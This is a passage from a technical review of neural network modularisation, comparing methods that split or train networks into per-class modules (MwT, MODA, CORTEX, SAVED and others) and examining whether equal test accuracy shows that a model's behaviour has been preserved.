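All the methods so far delete weights by a fixed rule. Csordás and colleagues instead learned a mask over the frozen weights, and Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki learn one for each class in *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*. Every weight gets a score, and the module for 5 consists of the highest-scoring weights, for example the top 10%. Training adjusts the scores until the selected weights separate 5s from everything else. A small extra layer at the end turns the network's ten outputs into a yes or no.

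Left to itself, this procedure picks different weights for each module, and the composed model grows with every class. Kingetsu and colleagues want a small composed model, so they add a penalty:

penalty = α × average distance between a module's scores and the mean scores of all modules

A larger α makes the modules share more weights. When each module kept 10% of the original weights, a model that recognises two digits needed 17.5% of them without the penalty and 12.2% with it. Sharing is useful for running a small model on a cheap device, but much less useful for studying or repairing one class at a time.

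These modules keep a tenth of the weights, while Pan and Rajan's kept about two-thirds, yet the accuracy is similar. On the four digit networks, the composed models scored between 95.92% and 96.75%, better than Pan and Rajan's on two, equal on one and worse on one. On the four clothing networks, they scored 0.8 to 2.1 points lower than Pan and Rajan's. For the smallest digit network, the composed model scored 96.47%, higher than the 94.91% of Pan and Rajan's original network. This is possible because the extra layer is newly trained, so the composed model can correct the original's mistakes.

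The method also works on convolutional networks without special treatment, although a strong penalty reduced their accuracy. Each class needs its own round of training, so the amount of training grows with the number of classes, and Kingetsu and colleagues advise against using the method when there are very many classes.

### Cutting between layers

A network can also be cut crosswise, into groups of consecutive layers. *DeepArc*, a method for making networks cheaper to maintain, looks for neighbouring layers that do much the same work. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NeuSemSlice*, explain how it compares them. For each layer one makes a table M, whose entry for images a and b is the product of the layer's responses to the two. The entry is large if the layer treats the images alike. The similarity of layers i and j is then

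similarity = (Mᵢ · Mⱼ) / (‖Mᵢ‖ ‖Mⱼ‖)

which is 1 if the two tables have the same pattern. If one layer puts two 5s close together and a 6 far away, and the next layer does the same, the second has added little. In a network of 110 convolutional layers, arranged in 54 blocks, *DeepArc* finds that blocks 25 to 36 form one such module and blocks 38 to 50 another.

These modules are stages of processing, and none of them can recognise a 5 by itself. Dividing the network this way does not reduce accuracy, because the layers still run in the same order with the same weights. Accuracy can change only when an engineer uses the modules to decide what to remove or retrain. The project page of *DeepArc* reports that retraining under 20% of the neurons was enough to repair weak models and made training 32.85% faster.

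Removing layers that seem redundant can greatly reduce accuracy. Zhou and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, removed the layers that *DeepArc* marks as redundant, those with a similarity above 0.99. Only two of their six networks had such layers. VGG16 lost 32% of its weights, and its accuracy fell to 14.84% on a problem with ten classes. ResNet101 lost about 11% of its layers and still scored 84.77%. Two layers can arrange the images in nearly the same way without being interchangeable, because the next layer depends on the particular form of its input.

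Their own method applies the same formula to neurons. For each class and each layer, it ranks the neurons by importance and keeps adding them until the selected neurons reproduce the pattern of the whole layer. The number of neurons can therefore vary, which matters because a fixed percentage would be wrong for some classes. When Zhou and colleagues silenced the second most important tenth of the neurons for a class, accuracy was still 81.8% on one class but fell to zero on three others. On AlexNet, an older image classifier, their method removed half of the weights and lowered accuracy by 0.38 points, while taking a fixed percentage lowered it by around 70. However, they then pool the neurons of all the classes, so the result is one smaller network rather than modules that can be run separately.

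### What later tests found

Most of this evidence comes from small networks that sort images into a few classes, and success nearly always meant accuracy on test images. Two papers from 2026 go beyond this in different ways.

*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) chains modules together, using the output of one as input to another. A single network learned several operations on binary sequences, including addition, multiplication and squaring. The experimenters extracted the parts for each operation and used them to compute a(a + b) in two ways. One fed the addition module's output into the multiplication module together with a, and the other used the equivalent form a² + ab. At two settings, both constructions did at least as well as the full network, with no retraining. Chaining modules is closer to how programmers use them than voting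 is. But the network was trained with a weight penalty that encourages sparse connections, and arithmetic has exact parts that recognising a shirt may not have.

Lee and colleagues had less success with images. They learned masks over frozen weights, much as Kingetsu and colleagues did, but looked for modules that were separate and also preserved the original model's answers in close cases. They split a language model successfully on 14 topics but could not split the same model on a news task with four. They also failed to split two image classifiers, one convolutional and one a transformer (the design behind most language models), at any setting. The image modules became more alike as their answers became more faithful to the original's, and separating them changed too many answers.

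Lee and colleagues suspect that image networks spread the information about a class over features that many classes share. If so, a better algorithm for cutting won't help much, because the classes can't be cleanly separated. Pan and Rajan's results fit this explanation. In 11 of the 16 networks from 2020, even the average overlap was not below Lee and colleagues' limit of 0.5.

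## Does training a network to be modular avoid the loss of accuracy?

Nothing in ordinary training makes a network use separate weights for different classes. Qi and colleagues tracked the image classifier VGG16 through 200 passes over its training images and found that it used most of its kernels for every image throughout, so the kernels used for different classes overlapped heavily. Splitting such a network after training produces either large modules that share most of their weights or small ones that lack necessary weights.

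Modular training is meant to make a network modular while keeping it accurate. It adds terms to the loss, the number that training reduces, and these terms increase when the network uses the same parts for different classes. On image classifiers, the best method so far lowers accuracy by well under one percentage point on average, but on harder problems its modules are often far from separate. One method for language models improves on ordinary training.

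### Separating classes with masks

Qi and colleagues' method, modularizing while training (MwT), attaches a small layer called a mask generator to each convolutional layer. For each image, the mask generator gives every kernel a number from 0 to just under 1, and the network multiplies the kernel's output by that number. A kernel that gets 0 has no influence on the answer for that image.

Two extra terms then compare the masks of different images by cosine similarity. For lists without negative numbers, this similarity ranges from 0 (no kernel in common) to 1 (the same kernels in the same proportions).

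cohesion loss = 1 − average similarity between masks of images in the same class

coupling loss = average similarity between masks of images in different classes

total loss = classification loss + α × cohesion loss + β × coupling loss

The constants α and β weight the two terms. Qi and colleagues would have preferred the Jaccard index, but it treats each kernel as either in a set or not, and training requires a quantity that changes smoothly. The cohesion term was necessary because, without it, images of the same class began to use different kernels as the coupling fell.

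After training, each class's module keeps the kernels used for more than 90% of that class's training images. Qi and colleagues then discard the mask generators.

The MwT experiments used VGG16 and another common classifier, ResNet18, on two problems with ten classes each: small photographs (CIFAR10) and digits from house numbers (SVHN). Average accuracy was 93.29% with MwT, compared with 94.34% after ordinary training. On two smaller networks, MwT lost 1.13 percentage points of accuracy, while CNNSplitter, which searches a trained network for the kernels each class needs, lost 2.89. The average Jaccard index between modules was 0.22 for MwT and 0.58 for CNNSplitter. Random modules of the same size as MwT's would score about 0.08, so even MwT's modules share many more kernels than chance would explain.

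The comparison slightly favors MwT, because CNNSplitter's accuracy is measured on a composed model, while MwT's is measured on the whole network before it is split. Qi and colleagues treat these two kinds of accuracy as similar, but later tests showed that they can differ enormously.

### MODA's three losses

*DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* presents MODA, which has no mask generators. Its extra terms act directly on the outputs of the neurons, known as activations. Let y be the list of activations in one layer for one image, and let cos be the cosine similarity of two such lists. MODA adds three losses:

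affinity loss = 1 − average of cos(y, y′) over pairs of images in the same class

dispersion loss = average of cos(y, y′) over pairs of images in different classes

compactness loss = average sum of the activations in y

total loss = classification loss + α × affinity + β × dispersion + γ × compactness

Each of the three is an average over the layers, with α and β set to 1 and γ to 0.3. In a convolutional layer, y holds one number per kernel, the average of that kernel's output across the image.

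Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network has to tell 5s from 6s. Here are the activations for four images early and late in training.

| Image | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 | (4, 3) | (4, 0) |
| Second 5 | (3, 4) | (3, 0) |
| First 6 | (3, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Second 6 | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |

Early on, the two 5s have a similarity of (4×3 + 3×4)/(5×5) = 0.96, and the two 6s have a similarity of 0.80. The average is 0.88, so the affinity loss is 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. The four pairs of a 5 and a 6 have similarities of 0.96, 0.60, 1.00 and 0.80, so the dispersion loss is their average, 0.84. The activations add up to 7 on average for the 5s and 6 for the 6s, so the compactness loss is 6.5. Late in training, the first neuron responds only to 5s and the second only to 6s. The affinity and dispersion losses are then both zero, and the compactness loss has fallen to 4.

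The compactness loss pushes small activations that the dispersion loss leaves behind to zero. If a 5 produced activations of (4, 0.1), their similarity to a 6's activations of (0, 4) would be only about 0.02, so the dispersion loss would barely penalize the 0.1. But MODA counts any activation above zero as active when it builds modules, so the second neuron would end up in the module for 5. Leaving out the compactness loss made modules larger and raised accuracy by only about 0.2 points.

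The module for a class keeps each neuron that is active on at least 90% of the class's training images. MODA builds a composed model by merging the chosen modules into one network, with a single copy of any neuron they share. The composed model runs without further training.

### What MODA loses and how separate its modules are

MODA's developers trained VGG16, ResNet18 and MobileNet (a small network designed for phones) on five collections of images. These were SVHN, CIFAR10, CIFAR100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and two sets of larger photographs from ImageNet, one with 100 random classes and one with 100 breeds of dog. Across the 15 combinations, accuracy averaged 83.7% with MODA and 83.9% with ordinary training. The largest drop was for ResNet18 on CIFAR10, from 93.37% to 90.94%. VGG16 on CIFAR100 gained 0.65 percentage points.

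The composed models were almost as accurate as the ordinary network. With VGG16 on CIFAR10, models composed for anything from two classes to all of them averaged 94.5%, compared with 95.2% for the ordinary network on the same classes. GradSplitter, a method that cuts after training, scored slightly higher than MODA at 94.7%, but its modules kept 58.7% of the weights, compared with 2.7% for MODA's. Modular training did better on CIFAR100, where MODA matched the ordinary network at 78.2% and GradSplitter fell to 47.3%.

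MODA's best-known figures are a module size as low as 2.1% of the network's weights and an overlap between modules of 1.4%. Both come from the easiest problem, VGG16 on house numbers. The overlap is the number of weights that two modules share divided by the number in the whole network, so small modules always have a small overlap. This differs from the Jaccard index, but if the modules are roughly equal in size, dividing the overlap by (twice the module size minus the overlap) gives the index approximately.

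| Network and images | Module size | Overlap | Approximate Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, house numbers | 2.1% | 1.4% | 0.50 |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 2.7% | 1.4% | 0.35 |
| VGG16, dog breeds | 7.9% | 7.4% | 0.88 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR100 | 22.7% | 14.6% | 0.47 |
| MobileNet, dog breeds | 72.7% | 70.9% | 0.95 |
| ResNet18, dog breeds | 99.1% | 99.1% | 1.00 |

Two modules for house numbers therefore share half of their combined weights. Most of the sharing happens early in the network, which makes sense because recognizing any class requires detecting edges and corners. In VGG16 on CIFAR10, pairs of modules shared over 99% of the weights in each of the first three convolutional layers and under 0.15% in each of the last three.

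On dog breeds, VGG16's modules are small mainly because training switched off most of the network for every breed. Any two of these modules share about 94% of their weights. ResNet18's modules for the same images are practically the whole network, so although its accuracy held up, this hardly shows that a network can become modular without losing accuracy. The same caveat applies less strongly to three other combinations with ImageNet photographs, where modules kept between 73% and 98% of the weights. In the remaining 11 combinations, the average loss was still small, at 0.36 points.

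### Why the two papers disagree about MwT

MODA's developers also tested MwT. Models composed from MwT's VGG16 modules scored 47.9% on CIFAR10, more than 40 points below the ordinary network, and 6.8% on CIFAR100. Yet Qi and colleagues report that reusing modules lowers accuracy by only 0.8 points on average.

The two groups composed the modules differently. Qi and colleagues merge the chosen modules, add a new output layer with random weights, and train the result for a few more passes, for example five, on images of the chosen classes. Their method needs this training because a random output layer can't classify anything without it. MODA's developers left the training out when they composed MwT's modules, because MODA doesn't need it and because, they argue, retraining hides how good the modules are.

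MwT's modules probably do so badly without it because they have lost their mask generators. During training, a mask switched off the kernels that a particular image didn't need and weakened some of the others. The composed model has no masks, so a picture of a cat also activates, at full strength, kernels that training had reserved for ships. MODA has no mask generators to remove, because its neurons learn to stay inactive without them.

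Both figures can therefore be right. An engineer who has the training images and only wants a smaller classifier can follow Qi and colleagues and expect to lose about a point. Someone who has inspected a module and wants to reuse exactly what they inspected can't retrain it afterwards, and for that purpose MODA's figure is the relevant one. (The 0.8 points may also be slightly off. In the reuse results of Qi and colleagues, all four accuracies for ten-class models equal those of the unsplit networks to the last digit, although the composed models have fewer kernels. They are probably not separate measurements.)

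The papers also measure the size of MwT's VGG16 modules for CIFAR10 differently. One reports that the modules keep 17.28% of the kernels, and the other that they keep 52.2% of the weights. The percentages differ because MwT divides only the convolutional layers, and over half of this network's weights are in other layers.

Before the networks are split into modules, the two papers' accuracies for MwT differ by less than 0.6 points on the four combinations of network and dataset that both tested. MwT did poorly only on networks and images that weren't in the original MwT paper. On the 100 random ImageNet classes, MobileNet averaged 23.51% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 38.98. The spread would be about that wide if one run reached about 68% and the other two learned nothing. This looks like unstable training rather than a consistent loss of accuracy from modularity, and better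 settings might fix it.

### Transformers and language models

MwT and MODA both work on older image classifiers, and both papers list this as a limitation. Transformers have no convolutional kernels and often use neurons whose output is rarely exactly zero.

*NeMo* (Bi, Qi and colleagues, 2025) extends MwT by choosing individual neurons instead of kernels, since every network has neurons. It trains with a contrastive loss, which generally makes examples of the same class more alike inside the network and examples of different classes less alike. On two transformers and four convolutional networks, the modules were 1.72% more accurate on average than those of the previous best modular training method, and 58.10% smaller. This comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost relative to an ordinary network. The tasks were again classification, so the results are not evidence about models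 that write text.

*CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) works with much larger language models. Meng, Tang and Wong object that MwT and MODA penalise similarity between classes, which may discourage useful sharing. CORTEX therefore has a shared module as well as a specialised module for each domain, such as mathematics or law. It divides the network's weights into small groups, such as those belonging to one attention head, a unit that lets a transformer combine information from different words. Each group has assignment weights, which add up to 1 and measure how far the group belongs to each module.

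CORTEX learns these assignments from gradients. The gradient for a domain gives the direction and size of the change in the weights that the domain's examples call for. For each group of weights, CORTEX computes the following scores:

shared score = average cosine similarity between the gradients of every two domains

score for domain d = (size of d's gradient) / (total size of all domains' gradients) − average cosine similarity between d's gradient and the others

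If examples from all domains would change the group in the same way, it moves towards the shared module. If mathematical examples would change it greatly in a way that examples from other domains would not, it moves towards the mathematics module. The assignments control how strongly each domain's examples change the group. For example, if it belongs 0.1 to the shared module, 0.8 to mathematics and 0.02 to each of five other domains, mathematical examples change it at 90% of normal strength and legal texts at 12%. In Cloud and colleagues' gradient routing, a person decides such assignments beforehand.

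Meng and colleagues trained a model with 160 million weights on six artificial tasks, such as reversing or adding numbers. They also further trained two existing language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B (8 and 32 billion weights), on six kinds of text. The table shows averages over the six tasks or kinds of text. For the Qwen models, it shows the loss in predicting text, where lower is better.

| Model | Ordinary training | CORTEX | Random assignments |
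|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, exact answers | 90.1% | 97.6% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, loss | 1.87 | 1.73 | 1.92 |
| Qwen3-32B, loss | 1.61 | 1.48 | 1.66 |

CORTEX beat ordinary training in every domain at all three sizes. The models in the random assignments column serve as a control. They had the same restrictions on which examples could change which weights, but their modules were fixed and arbitrary, and they did worse than ordinary models. So dividing a network badly reduces accuracy, and CORTEX's gain comes from learning a suitable division. On standard question sets, CORTEX also beat the strongest rival modular method in nine of 12 comparisons.

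But these modules are less independent than MODA's. The finished model has to run whole, so the mathematics module can't run alone. Removing a module from Qwen3-8B raised the loss on its own domain by 0.156 on average and on the other domains by only 0.011. The effect is clearly selective, but the resulting loss on the affected domain is about 1.89, close to the ordinary model's 1.87. The Qwen models had learned mathematics and law before CORTEX started, and most of that knowledge evidently survives the removal.

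### Letting modules compete

The methods described so far require each training example's class or domain. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, let the division emerge without using labels to guide it. They divide a layer of 512 neurons into, for example, four modules. For each image, the network keeps the module with the strongest overall response on and sets the others to zero.

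Two extra loss terms control how the modules compete for images. One rewards a clear winner for each image, and the other rewards even use of the modules across a batch. Without the second term, a module that started slightly ahead would win more images, learn more from them and soon win every image, leaving three quarters of the layer unused.

On 100 ImageNet classes, the modular network reached 57.84% accuracy, compared with 58.77% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR100, the modular network was about a point more accurate, but results varied by more than two points between runs. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, used the same module about three times as often as they would by chance. A larger ResNet-18 gained 0.76 points, and a small vision transformer gained or lost 0.40 points depending on the layer.

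A network trained with competing modules depends on the competition. When Rossigneux and Haroun trained two layers this way and then switched all the modules on, accuracy fell from 59.42% to 36.24%. Modules that had always worked together during training also did badly when only one of them was left on.

The specialisation is only partial. When Rossigneux and Haroun removed a module from the second of the three layers they studied, accuracy fell by 22.4 points on the classes that mostly used it and by 11.4 points on the rest. That gap of 11.0 points is hardly larger than the 10.6 they found when they removed arbitrary blocks from an ordinary network. The difference was clearer in the third layer, where the gap was 18.2 points for modules and 6.8 for arbitrary blocks. They modularised at most three layers and tested no language models, and they say this is too little to claim modular computation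 throughout a network.

### The price now

Modular training takes longer than ordinary training, though the difference has shrunk. In Qi and colleagues' tests, MwT doubled the average training time, from 53 to 107 minutes. Extracting the modules then took 18 seconds, whereas CNNSplitter needed almost three hours to split an already trained network, so MwT was faster overall. MODA adds about 33% to ordinary training time. CORTEX adds 18 to 24% to each training step but doesn't slow the finished model. It also needs 1.46 to 2.30 times as much memory during training, because it stores a gradient for every domain.

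Results also depend on tuning. Qi and colleagues chose α and β separately for each network and set of images, with β ranging from 1.5 to 3.5. MODA used one setting throughout, which is more convenient, but its developers had looked at test accuracy when they chose it, so its small average loss may be slightly understated. They found that raising β, which separates the classes more, lowered accuracy. With sparse competition, accuracy depended on which layer was divided. Dividing the first of the three layers lowered accuracy from 58.80% to 57.16%, while dividing the last raised it by 0.32 points, though each figure comes from a single run. Using 16 modules instead of four lowered accuracy by about another point.

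MODA and CORTEX also require someone to decide the modules' purposes before training starts. Meng and colleagues warn that CORTEX depends on meaningful domain labels and may work less well when domains overlap or labels are noisy. It also depends on the size of the weight groups, because the assignments become noisy if the groups are too small and the modules can't specialise if they are too large. An engineer who wants MODA's modules in a finished image classifier has to do a whole new training run, not just the extra third, whereas CORTEX can start from an existing language model.

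For a classifier with ten classes, modular training produces small modules, loses between 0 and about 2.5 points of accuracy, and takes roughly a third longer than ordinary training. With 100 classes of detailed photographs, the network also keeps its accuracy, but its modules largely overlap. CORTEX can make language models more accurate, but its modules don't run on their own. Nobody has yet trained a large model whose modules are accurate, separate and able to run alone.

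## Does equal test accuracy show that behaviour has been preserved?

Two classifiers can have the same test accuracy and still disagree on many inputs, because accuracy measures how many answers are correct, not which ones. If an original network and its composed model each classify 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, the 50 images that each gets wrong may be the same, partly overlap, or be entirely different.

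| | Errors on the same images | Errors on different images |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 950 | 900 |
| Only the original correct | 0 | 50 |
| Only the composed model correct | 0 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 0 |
| Accuracy of each model | 95% | 95% |
| Images with different answers | 0 to 50 | 100 |

If the errors fall on different images, the models disagree on 10% of the test set. Even if they fall on the same images, the models can disagree on up to 5%, since one may call a 5 a 6 while the other calls it a 3. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) gives the general limits for two models with error rates e₁ and e₂:

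|e₁ − e₂| ≤ disagreement ≤ e₁ + e₂

Equal accuracy is weaker evidence of preserved behaviour when the models are less accurate. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that if two models both have accuracy α, the share of inputs that both get right can be anything from 2α − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to α. At 95% accuracy the share lies between 90% and 95%, but at 60% it can be as low as 20%.

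Pan and Rajan's smallest digit network made 509 errors before the split and 510 after it, so the two versions could disagree on anywhere from 1 to 1,019 test inputs.

Two networks trained from different random starting weights disagree about as often as they are wrong, according to *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025). So if a network has a 5% error rate and its composed model disagrees with it on 5% of images, the composed model is no closer to the original than a newly trained network would be.

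### Evidence from compressed models

Researchers have studied this problem much more in compressed language models than in modules. Compression resembles decomposition in that it deletes or rounds off weights while trying to preserve the model's answers. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. Across the 145, the median share of questions that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 correct answers became wrong and 34 wrong answers became correct. Such an exact balance is more likely to occur by chance in a small test, so the median is the better guide.

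Gains and losses can balance even though a question usually has several wrong answers and only one right one. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, attribute this to the margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. On a set of exam questions, one large model's average margin was 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Compression mostly changes answers with narrow margins, so it changed 5.0% of this model's correct answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones, and some of the wrong ones became right. In the same paper, deleting more weights with a pruning method called Wanda changed more answers but barely affected accuracy.

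Singh also calculates how large a test must be to show that two models' accuracies differ by less than a chosen amount m. If the true accuracies are equal and one model is right where the other is wrong on a share d of the questions, the test needs about 6.18 × d/m² questions to have an 80% chance of showing this. For d = 5% and m = half a percentage point, that is about 12,400 questions, more than the 10,000 images in the standard digit test. So an engineer who wants to show that the accuracies are this close has to estimate the disagreement d anyway.

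Small differences between methods are equally unreliable. Singh compared two compression methods on eight combinations of model and task, and in five of them, which method did better depended on the random sample of text used to guide the compression. Decomposition methods also use sampled examples to decide what to keep, so a lead of a fraction of a point between them may also mean little.

Differences in individual answers matter when other systems or decisions depend on the original model's particular answers, but not to someone who only needs a certain share to be correct. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that changed predictions can needlessly disrupt whatever people have built around the first model. For example, a bank may know that its digit reader confuses 1s with 7s and have a clerk check those cheques. If the composed model has the same accuracy but confuses 3s with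 5s, the clerk will check the wrong cheques. Similarly, a composed model that makes different mistakes may fail a safety test that the original passed.

An engineer can measure disagreement directly by comparing the two models' answers. This requires no correct labels, so it can be done on any number of unlabelled inputs from everyday use. In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) had already proposed a measure of this kind for compressed models, called label loyalty.

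### The decompositionality contract

Lee and colleagues want to measure disagreement where a split is most likely to cause it, near the decision boundary. Let F be the original network and G the composed model. An input counts as near the boundary if some other input within a distance τ of it lies on the boundary. Boundary disagreement is then

Dis = probability that G(x) ≠ F(x), given that x is near F's boundary

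A network is decomposable, in their sense, if someone can split it into modules that satisfy three conditions:

Dis ≤ ε

overlap of A and B ≤ γ for every two modules A and B

relative size of A ≤ 1 − η for every module A

They call this a contract between the original and its parts. In their experiments ε is 0.1, so the composed model may change at most 10% of the answers near the boundary. The other two conditions limit overlap and size, with γ at 0.5 and η at 0.3.

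A theorem connects boundary disagreement to disagreement on all inputs:

total disagreement ≤ ε + δ

Here δ is the probability that an input lies away from the boundary and the two models disagree on it. The bound holds because every disagreement happens either near the boundary or away from it, and these have probabilities of at most ε and δ respectively. A tighter bound is possible because ε applies only to inputs near the boundary. If those make up a fifth of all inputs and ε is 0.1, total disagreement is at most 0.02 + δ.

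The theorem is correct, but its usefulness depends on how well we know δ, which the contract does not limit. A composed model could fully meet the first condition by agreeing with the original on every scrawled digit, yet classify every clearly written 5 as a 6. An ordinary accuracy test would catch this error, so boundary disagreement should be measured in addition to test accuracy.

Lee and colleagues expect few changes away from the boundary because small changes to an input don't alter the answer there. But a split changes the network, not the input. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied that kind of change by compressing 19 language models in various ways and counting how often their top choice for the next word fragment changed. For small changes,

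share of changed decisions ≈ ½ × (density of margins at zero) × (average shift in margin)

The margin is the difference between the logarithms of the top two probabilities. Suppose that, near zero, each unit of margin contains 10% of decisions, and that compression shifts margins by 0.2 on average. Then about ½ × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1% of decisions change, with the factor of ½ included because half of the shifts widen the margin. This estimate supports checking the closest decisions first. With the most severe compression, however, between 94% and 100% of decisions changed, and they can't all have been close. Lee and colleagues remove half of each module's units, which is not a small change, so the average shift has to be measured before anyone assumes that it is small.

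### How SAVED builds and checks the modules

Lee and colleagues' procedure for meeting the contract, SAVED, has four phases. The V stands for "verification-driven", but they report no verification experiment.

In the first phase, SAVED makes one copy of the network for each class. The copy for class k outputs the score for k and the highest score of any other class. For example, if the original gives 3.1 to the digit 5, 2.9 to 6 and less to the rest, the copy for 5 outputs 3.1 and 2.9, and the copy for 6 outputs 2.9 and 3.1. The composed model chooses the class whose copy gives it the highest score, here 5. At this point the composed model always agrees with the original because it compares the same ten scores, so any later disagreement must come from what SAVED removes.

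The second phase generates inputs near the boundary. SAVED changes an ordinary example step by step, in a direction that favours another class, until the network's answer changes. The resulting input may lie well past the boundary, so SAVED then tests the midpoint between an input with the old answer and one with the new answer. It keeps the half of the interval in which the answer still changes, and repeats. Ten such steps shrink the interval by a factor of 1,024.

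In the third phase, SAVED learns a mask for each copy over the frozen weights, much as Csordás and colleagues did, but it uses the ordinary and generated inputs together and masks whole neurons (or channels, in a convolutional network). It masks whole units because masks over single weights left the modules with nearly the same contents. Each unit has a probability of being kept, which training rounds to keep or drop when it runs the module. Rounding provides no usable gradient, so training computes the gradient as if the probability had not been rounded. The target is to keep half of the units. SAVED then deletes the dropped units and trims the neighbouring layers so that their dimensions still match.

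The last phase combines the modules and checks the contract. Nobody can compute an input's exact distance to a large network's decision boundary, so SAVED uses the score margin, which is the highest score minus the second highest. It takes the 20% of ordinary examples with the smallest margins in the original network and counts how often the composed model's prediction differs from the original's. The generated inputs help train the masks but are not included in this count.

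### Which networks passed

Lee and colleagues trained a small version of the language model BERT on each of two tasks and then split it. The tasks were DBPedia, which has encyclopedia texts on 14 topics, and AG News, which has news items on four. On DBPedia, they also tried other ways of choosing what to keep.

| Task and method | Boundary disagreement | Highest overlap | Meets the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
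| DBPedia, SAVED | 0.0521 | 0.3629 | Yes |
| AG News, SAVED | 0.2125 | 0.3950 | No |
| DBPedia, SAVED with masks that start from weight size | 0.1272 | 0.9223 | No |
| DBPedia, Wanda on single weights | 0.0097 | 0.9940 | No |
| DBPedia, Wanda on whole units | 0.3795 | 0.9885 | No |
| DBPedia, units ranked by what they reveal about the topic | 0.3491 | 0.8668 | No |

The two image classifiers that failed were the convolutional network ResNet-34 and the transformer DeiT-small, both classifying images into the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Masking whole units kept their modules separate enough, and masking single weights could keep the answers more faithful, but neither method did both. DeiT-small did somewhat better than ResNet-34. Lee and colleagues report only which conditions these networks met, not how much disagreement there was, so readers cannot distinguish a near miss at 0.11 from a complete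 failure at 0.6.

Wanda has the lowest disagreement in the table, but its modules are near-copies of each other, in effect one smaller network running 14 times. Low disagreement alone does not make a decomposition good, because 14 complete copies of the original network would have no disagreement with it.

Separation alone is just as easy to achieve. Fourteen random halves of the network would meet the second and third conditions, but there is no reason to expect them to classify well. It is harder to find halves that differ and still classify well. SAVED found such halves on DBPedia only when every unit started with the same chance of being kept. When the starting masks were based on the size of the weights, all 14 modules ended up with mostly the same units, those with the largest weights.

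The AG News result also shows that a summary can hide many changed answers, even when it is far more detailed than a single accuracy figure. Lee and colleagues compared the two models' confusion matrices, which are tables of how often a model gives each answer to inputs of each true class. Among the close cases, the entries of the two tables differed by a total of 0.1697. Each changed answer leaves one cell and enters another, so it counts twice, and the net change was half that, or about 8.5% of the close cases. But 21.25% of the answers had changed, so about three in five of the changes cancelled out in the table.

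### What the 95% guarantee covers

The figure of 0.0521 comes from a sample, and the true rate may be higher. Lee and colleagues therefore add a term from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. For 95% confidence and n inputs it is

h = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

With n at about 14,000 close cases, h = √(3.69/28,000) = 0.0115, and the total of 0.0521 + 0.0115 = 0.0636 is still below 0.1. The reported total for AG News is 0.2473, which means that h was 0.0348 and n was about 1,520. Both values of n are a fifth of the size of the standard test sets, which hold 70,000 and 7,600 texts.

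The theorem behind this step instead defines n as the size of the whole sample, which for 70,000 texts would give a term of only 0.0051. That is too small, because texts with wide margins contribute nothing to the estimate. The published results evidently use the right number, and DBPedia passes with either one.

Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the inputs played no part in building the modules. The procedure Lee and colleagues describe uses the same dataset to learn the masks and to check the contract. If they also did this in their experiments, 0.0521 is probably too low, because masks tend to do better on the examples they were fitted to.

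Even with fresh data, a larger gap remains because the contract defines "near the boundary" by distance, SAVED measures it by score margin, and the theorem treats the two as interchangeable. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes the score margin, which is a difference between a network's outputs, from the distance to the boundary, which is measured between inputs. Suppose one image has a margin of 2 that falls by 10 for every unit of change to the image, and another has a margin of 1 that falls by 1. The first image is 0.2 units from the boundary and the second is 1 unit away, so the image with the larger margin is closer to the boundary.

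In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) ranked test images by margin and by estimated distance to the decision boundary. They did this for 32 image classifiers that had been through adversarial training, in which a network learns from deliberately altered images. The rank correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.85 and was at least 0.68 for all but two networks. At 0.85, the two rankings order about 92% of image pairs the same way, and at 0.28 they do so for 64%, compared with 50% by chance. Ngnawé and colleagues did not test ordinarily trained networks, and they warn that distances may mean little in fragile networks, where every image is close to the boundary. For text, it isn't obvious how to measure the distance between two inputs.

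The margin is arguably a better measure than distance to the boundary for judging a split. A split alters the scores, and an answer changes when the alteration is larger than the margin, however far away the nearest differently classified input is. Both Dutta and colleagues and Felicio found that changed answers were concentrated where margins were small. Distance matters instead for how the model copes with altered inputs. The figure of 0.0521 is therefore informative as the share of answers that changed among the fifth of the texts with the smallest margins, but it is not a guarantee about every input within some distance of the boundary.

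SAVED always counts the 20% of texts with the lowest margins as "least decided", however confident the network is. On an easy task, these will include many texts that the original network classified confidently. Some of the difference between DBPedia and AG News may come from this relative cutoff rather than from how well the networks split.

### One pass, and one very poor module

Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers largely keep their boundaries when split and that image models do not. The only support for the claim about language transformers is one small model on one task. The same kind of model failed on the other language task, with more than twice the permitted disagreement. The modules for all four topics in that task did poorly, disagreeing with the original model on 18% to 31% of close cases. Lee and colleagues suggest that with only four topics, each module has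 to cover more material with the same number of units. They acknowledge that the tasks also differ in subject, vocabulary and how finely they divide topics, so this explanation is untested.

The second half of the conclusion has somewhat more support, since two quite different image networks failed. DeiT is a transformer like BERT, so the transformer design alone can't make a network separable. But both networks were already trained, with their weights frozen, and were tested on a single image dataset. Modular training has produced small modules for the same ten classes with little loss of accuracy, although its developers measured only accuracy. Image classifiers may well be separable if separation is part of their training.

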